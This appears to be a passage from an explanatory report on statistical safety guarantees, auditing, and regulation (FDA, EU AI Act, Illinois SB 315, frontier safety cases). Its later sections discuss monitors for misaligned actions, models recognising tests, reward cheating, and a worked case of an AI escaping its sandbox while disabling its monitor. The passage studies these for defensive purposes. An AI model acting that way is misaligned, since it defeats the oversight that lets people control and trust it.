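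Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, turn this standard argument into a test for auditors of AI agents. If a safe and a harmful deployment produce the same records, and the auditor declines to decide with probability $r$, then the auditor's chance of deciding wrongly is at least $(1-r)/2$ in one of the two deployments. An auditor who abstains 20% of the time must be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of them. They built 272 such pairs in simulation and ran nine decision procedures on the records. Every procedure gave the same answers for both deployments in each pair. Behera and Payal constructed the pairs to be indistinguishable, so the experiment illustrates the limit but does not show how often auditors meet such cases.

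### How strong a hidden influence would have to be

Although an auditor cannot rule out hidden influences, it is possible to calculate how strong one would have to be to break the limit. This is called sensitivity analysis. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a common version, the marginal sensitivity model. Let $u$ be everything relevant that nobody recorded. The model limits how much $u$ can change the odds of treatment for people with the same recorded facts $x$:

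$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\frac{\mu(1\mid x,u)\,/\,\big(1-\mu(1\mid x,u)\big)}{\mu(1\mid x)\,/\,\big(1-\mu(1\mid x)\big)}\;\le\;\Lambda.$$

With $\Lambda=1$ there is no hidden influence. With $\Lambda=2$, it can at most double or halve the odds.

For each value of $\Lambda$, the model gives the worst harm rate consistent with the data. The formula is simple for a rare side effect that only the treatment can cause. Let $p$ be the rate among people who got the treatment and $e$ the share who got it. The rate if everyone got it is then at most

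$$p\,\big[e+(1-e)\Lambda\big],$$

because the rate among the untreated could be up to $\Lambda$ times as high as among the treated. Setting this equal to the limit $d$ gives the break-even strength,

$$\Lambda^*=\frac{d/p-e}{1-e}.$$

For the two hospitals, $p$ is 2%, $e$ is 0.4 and $d$ is 2.5%, so $\Lambda^*$ is about 1.42. An influence that shifts the odds of treatment by 42% could therefore break the limit, and the shift at the second hospital, a factor of 2, exceeds this. If only 1% of treated patients had side effects, $\Lambda^*$ would be 3.5. It would also be 3.5 if the rate were 2% but doctors had treated 90% of patients, because fewer patients would be untreated.

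The calculation should start from the upper confidence bound on the harm rate, not the estimate. A policy with an upper bound of 2.4% passes a test against a 2.5% limit, but its $\Lambda^*$ is only 1.07, so an almost negligible hidden influence would be enough to reverse the result.

Deciding whether 1.42 is a lot takes judgement. Jin and colleagues suggest leaving out each recorded fact in turn and seeing how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If leaving out blood pressure changes them by a factor of 1.8, a hidden fact as important as blood pressure could exceed the limit. In a study of job training, they instead compared the bounds with those from a randomised offer of the training. The policy that ignored hidden influences enrolled nearly everyone, while the robust policy, which allowed for them, was more selective. In data on Head Start, an American preschool programme, the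 policy that ignored them enrolled nobody, while the robust one gave priority to children from poorer families. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends that analysts who get a wide range of possible values collect data on the missing influence before trusting the estimate.

Conclusions about sequences of decisions are much more fragile, because a hidden influence can act at every step. A factor of 1.5 per decision compounds to about 58 over ten decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes analyses of sepsis care and of a trial for autistic children that measure the strength of the influence by $\Gamma$, a similar ratio of odds. Comparisons between policies could survive a $\Gamma$ above 5 when the influence affected only one decision, but became uninformative at about 1.5 when it affected every decision. Restricting the influence to one decision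 does not always help that much. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) reports that, in a sepsis simulator where the influence acted only on the first decision, conclusions remained valid for $\Gamma$ up to 1.7 with its own method and 1.23 with a naive one.

### A small randomised release

The strongest check is to use the new policy on a small random share of people and count the harms. Randomisation provides overlap and removes confounding. The auditor can weight every outcome equally and does not need a model of harms.

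The release has to be large enough. Suppose the true harm rate is 2.0%, the limit is 2.5%, and the auditor wants to show with one-sided 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. The usual normal approximation gives

$$n\approx\frac{1.645^2\times 0.02\times 0.98}{(0.025-0.020)^2}\approx 2{,}100.$$

With 2,100 cases, the policy has only about a 50% chance of passing, because the observed rate is about as likely to be above 2.0% as below it. An 80% chance requires about 5,000 cases. An exact test, which does not rely on the normal approximation, requires about 2,700 cases for a 50% chance. If the release covers 5% of patients, collecting 2,100 cases means waiting for 42,000 patients to arrive. An auditor who wants the same assurance for each of ten subgroups needs 2,100 cases in each.

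These numbers assume that the auditor looks at the results once, at a sample size fixed in advance. In practice, people want to look every day, and to stop early if things go badly. An ordinary test does not allow for this. Even if the true rate were exactly at the limit, a 5% test repeated after every case would pass eventually. A confidence sequence solves the problem by giving an upper bound $U_n$ after each case, with

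$$\Pr\big(C(\pi)\le U_n\text{ for every } n\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The auditor can check it at any time and stop for any reason, which is why statisticians call it anytime-valid.

An auditor can use a series of bets to test whether a policy's harm rate is below 2.5%. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 0.8 after each case with harm and by 0.98/0.975, or about 1.005, after each case without. If the true rate is 2.5%, the capital stays the same on average, and if the rate is higher, it shrinks. In either case, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who waits for 20 before approving a policy will wrongly approve it at most 5% of the time. If the true rate is 2.0%, reaching 20 takes about 5,400 cases on average. The auditor can also bet in the opposite direction, which can stop a bad release much sooner. If the true rate is 5%, an auditor betting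 on that rate reaches a capital of 20 after about 300 cases, of which about 15 are harms.

The choice of method makes an enormous difference. The monitor that Behera and Payal propose puts a margin around the observed harm rate in each of $G$ groups. After $n$ cases in a group, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2G\,n(n+1)/\alpha\big)}{2n}}.$$

The monitor approves the policy when the upper end of the interval is at or below the limit in every group, and holds it back when the lower end is above the limit in any group. With one group and $\alpha=0.05$, shrinking the margin to half a percentage point takes about 600,000 cases. The number is this large because the formula, like Hoeffding's inequality, doesn't take advantage of the low variance of rare harms. The simulations used a limit of 15% and covered 18 combinations of distance from the limit, group size and missing data. The monitor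 could reliably distinguish safe from harmful policies within 20,000 observations in only four of those combinations.

If the released policy chooses some actions at random, its records can also support anytime-valid bounds for other policies. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) builds such bounds from bets, and their coverage holds at the actual sample size. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) adds doubly robust versions and allows for policies whose value changes over time. While the released policy runs, an auditor could use these bounds to track how a stricter policy would perform. However, the bounds use importance weights, so they again require overlap.

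Monitoring also requires finding out what happened to each person, which can be slow or expensive. *CENTRY* (2026) describes prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones. It produces lower bounds on the risk, so it can raise an alarm but cannot certify that a policy is within its limit. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody had yet applied anytime-valid methods to judging whether evidence is sufficient for governance.

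Missing outcomes can bias the measured harm rate even in a randomised release. Suppose the true harm rate is 3%, but half of those harmed never return for follow-up, while everyone else does. The observed rate is then about 1.5%, and the policy passes easily. Behera and Payal's monitor assumes that whether data are missing is unrelated to harm, that the rate in each group is stable, and that the list of groups is complete. It gives no decision if someone declares a problem with how the data were collected, but it cannot detect an undeclared problem.

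All of this applies to observable harms, such as side effects. For the harm rate, which the chatbot policy had to limit, even a very large release gives only an upper and a lower bound. The lower bound is above zero only if the treatment does worse overall in some group. If 40% of people succeed without a treatment and 35% succeed with it, the treatment must harm at least 5% of them. An auditor can therefore sometimes prove that a policy meets or breaks a limit on this kind of harm, but if the limit falls between the two bounds, no amount of monitoring can show whether the policy meets it.

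## What regulators ask for

A guarantee that passes every check an outsider can run may still not be what a regulator wants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union's AI Act and a new audit law in Illinois all call for developers to assess and manage risk. None of them requires a proof that harm will stay under a limit with a stated probability, though the AI Act does require developers to test some systems against probabilistic thresholds.

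### Approving a device that will change

Manufacturers of medical devices normally need FDA's permission again before they make a significant change. This is awkward for an insulin pump that learns, because its dosing policy is supposed to change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how to get permission in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan along with the device, and if FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without further submissions. The plan has three parts:

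1. A description of the planned changes.
2. The methods for developing, validating and implementing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

These recommendations are not binding, but they tell a manufacturer what FDA expects to see.

A company could write such a plan for the insulin policy that researchers tested on simulated patients. The description would state that the pump may adjust $CR$ between 5 and 15 and $CF$ between 15 and 25, automatically and separately for each patient. The methods would include the held-out safety test with $\delta=0.05$. This test suits the template well because it sets the pass mark before the search begins, keeps the test records separate from the training records, and specifies that the pump keeps its current settings after a failure.

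Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that some changes still need a new submission. Lowering the smallest allowed $CR$ to 4 would probably need one, because the authorised range does not go below 5.

### What a reviewer would still have to ask

The theorem's 5% is the maximum chance that one update makes hypoglycaemia worse for one patient, but a reviewer has to consider everyone who wears the pump. If 10,000 people each get one update, up to 500 of them, on average, could end up with worse settings under the guarantee. If the pump updates every month and each update has an independent 5% chance of doing harm, a patient has a 46% chance of at least one harmful update in a year. These are worst cases, and no harmful policy passed the test in the simulations. But to promise 5% per patient per year, a company would have to run each monthly test at about 0.4%, which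 takes about 1.8 times as many records with Hoeffding's inequality.

The reviewer would also need to know which settings each update is compared with. If the plan allowed every update to raise hypoglycaemia by 2% over the previous settings, twelve updates could raise it by 27%. Comparing every update with the settings that FDA authorised would prevent this.

The definition of hypoglycaemia also matters. If the score counts minutes spent below 70 mg/dL, replacing an hour at 65 with half an hour at 45 would halve the score, although the half-hour at 45 is far more dangerous. The safety proof would still be correct even though the patient would be worse off.

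The guarantee does not cover the period before the first update, when the pump has to draw its settings at random to create overlap. In effect, the company is asking to run a small experiment on each customer. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the $CR$ range alone allows a food dose of anywhere from 4 to 12 units. A physician may consider every setting in the range acceptable for a particular patient, but the reviewer would need evidence for that.

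Patients also override their pumps. If someone feels unwell and halves the suggested dose, the log still records the correct probability for the settings the pump drew that morning. The estimate is therefore valid as long as people keep overriding the pump in the same way, but not if the software discards days with an override. Patients are more likely to override aggressive settings when those settings are causing trouble, so the remaining days would make aggressive settings look safer than they are.

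Neighbouring days also tend to resemble each other. An infection can disturb blood sugar for a week, and those seven days provide less information about the future than seven days spread over a year. Hoeffding's margin assumes independent records, so it would be too narrow.

After an update, the company has to watch for harm. A patient who used to have two episodes of hypoglycaemia a week might now have three. If episodes occur independently, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 14 weeks of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Pooling data from 100 patients would reveal the increase in about a day if it affected all of them, but would hide it if it affected only one.

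The FDA requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. All the evidence for this policy comes from a simulator, and a theorem about updates cannot show that the pump was safe to begin with, so the company would need a trial in people.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts detailed duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems, but those duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review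 lists law enforcement among the stand-alone fields and medical devices among the regulated products.

The insulin pump would therefore have until August 2028, and European versions of the rules for pretrial release and public insurance would probably have until December 2027. Ride coupons would probably not count as high-risk. The Omnibus also has a relief mechanism for particular sectors (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026), which may change what medical device makers have to do.

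The table sets the main duties in the 2024 text against what the insulin test could offer.

| Duty | What the held-out test could contribute | What the company must show in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A test against a limit and an error rate fixed in advance | That it measured the right harms and considered foreseeable misuse |
| Data (Article 10) | Exact propensities and a known range of settings with overlap | That the records represent the people who will use the pump |
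| Human oversight (Article 14) | A return to the current settings when a candidate fails | That somebody can understand, override and stop the pump |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Confidence bounds on performance | That the pump copes with faulty sensors, false records and changes in the patient |

Article 9 is the most favourable to a statistical guarantee because it requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose. A limit on the hypoglycaemia score with $\delta=0.05$ fits that description. But the Act does not set the threshold or specify how certain a developer must be of meeting it. A company could argue that an average score on a test set is enough, without a confidence bound.

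The same article requires the company to consider misuse it can reasonably foresee. Some people enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten, to make the pump give a larger dose. With $CR=10$ and $CF=20$, a false entry of 60 grams adds 6 units, enough to lower blood glucose by about 120 mg/dL. The guarantee covers this misuse only at the rate at which it occurred in the company's records, so it doesn't cover it at all if the records come from a closely supervised study in which nobody did it.

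Human oversight can also undermine a guarantee. When a doctor can reject the algorithm's recommendations, patients are treated under a policy that mixes the algorithm's choices with the doctor's, and a proof about the algorithm alone doesn't apply to that policy.

Article 10 gives regulators a reason to look at the assumptions behind a proof. It requires developers to identify gaps in their data and to state what they assume the data represent. For the clinic that never treated anyone in group B, honest documentation would reveal the missing overlap and show that the side-effect rate for B came from a regression. Whether anyone notices in practice depends on how closely they read the documents.

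### Annual audits in Illinois

The rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, concern much rarer and larger harms. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of these companies, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. A first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

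The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

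Once a year, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer checks whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must explain any material deviation, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

These duties are mostly about process. The developer defines its own thresholds, and the framework and audit provisions do not require any bound on the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for similar rules in California and the EU. It draws on standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI but sets no limit on harm.

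A developer could still put a statistical limit in its framework. It would then have to comply with that limit, and the auditor would have to check whether it did. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would probably protect a developer whose proof was sound but whose overlap assumption turned out to be false, unless the developer had reason to doubt that assumption.

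A limit on catastrophes would be very hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a million leads to a catastrophe, a developer would need about 3 million representative conversations without one. Even that limit would be far too weak, because it would allow up to a thousand catastrophes in a billion conversations. The harm limits used in language-model training are no substitute for a limit on catastrophes, because they apply to the average score of ordinary answers.

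California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. A register can help a developer find a qualified auditor, but it does not determine what evidence the auditor should accept.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for developers to produce evidence earlier, during training, by preparing structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised, evidence-based argument that a particular way of deploying a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

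This is a company's position, not a law. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models at the time, and it resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

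The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the evidence that the September guidelines call for. Developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep transcripts that nobody can alter. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and stop a run if this recognition passes a set threshold. A live monitor should catch nearly all misaligned actions and pause the run before they do harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model.

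A statistical bound could support part of such a case. If a developer plants 300 misaligned actions in test transcripts and the monitor catches all of them, its miss rate on actions of that kind is below 1% at 95% confidence. But the developer has to think of the actions to plant, and a model in training may find a kind that the test doesn't include. This is the overlap problem again, and the model may be better than its developers at finding such actions.

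OpenAI has also called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). By December, the company's leaders were proposing that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would define these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

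### Whether a number makes better evidence

Some researchers want safety cases to include probabilities. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives developers the option to assign a probability to each claim in the argument and combine these into an overall estimate of risk. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

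The best reason to ask for numbers is that people can check whether they are wrong. If a company claims that at most 2.5% of patients will have a side effect, a hospital can count how many do, but nobody can check a claim that safeguards are "adequate" in the same way. A number fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to lower its standard when a product is late. And a theorem's assumptions have to be explicit, while those behind a verbal argument are often left unstated.

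The list is useful only if someone reads it. A summary for senior officials may give the limit and the 95% figure but omit the overlap condition, and an auditor checking compliance with a framework may never examine that condition. The company also chooses the harm measure and usually knows the data far better than the regulator does, so it can pick a harm that is easy to bound. A precise result on that harm may then draw attention away from other harms.

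Combining failure probabilities can make a safety estimate less reliable, because the result depends on an assumption about how the safeguards fail together. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in 1% of runs and the monitor misses 5% of escapes in its own tests. If the two failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run in 2,000. If every method of escape also disables the monitor, it happens in one run in 100. Both safeguards may have passed their own tests in either case.

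Older industries have dealt with such problems for decades. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the history of safety cases in safety-critical industries to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI.

The value of a safety guarantee to a regulator depends heavily on how likely its assumptions are to hold. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the assumptions behind the insulin guarantee are true. If they are, the chance of a harmful update is at most 5%. If they are false, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the chance could be as high as 100%. The overall bound is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 = 24%. Reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 1% would lower it only to about 21%. Checking the assumptions until the reviewer was 95% sure of them would lower it to about 10%, without changing the test or adding records.
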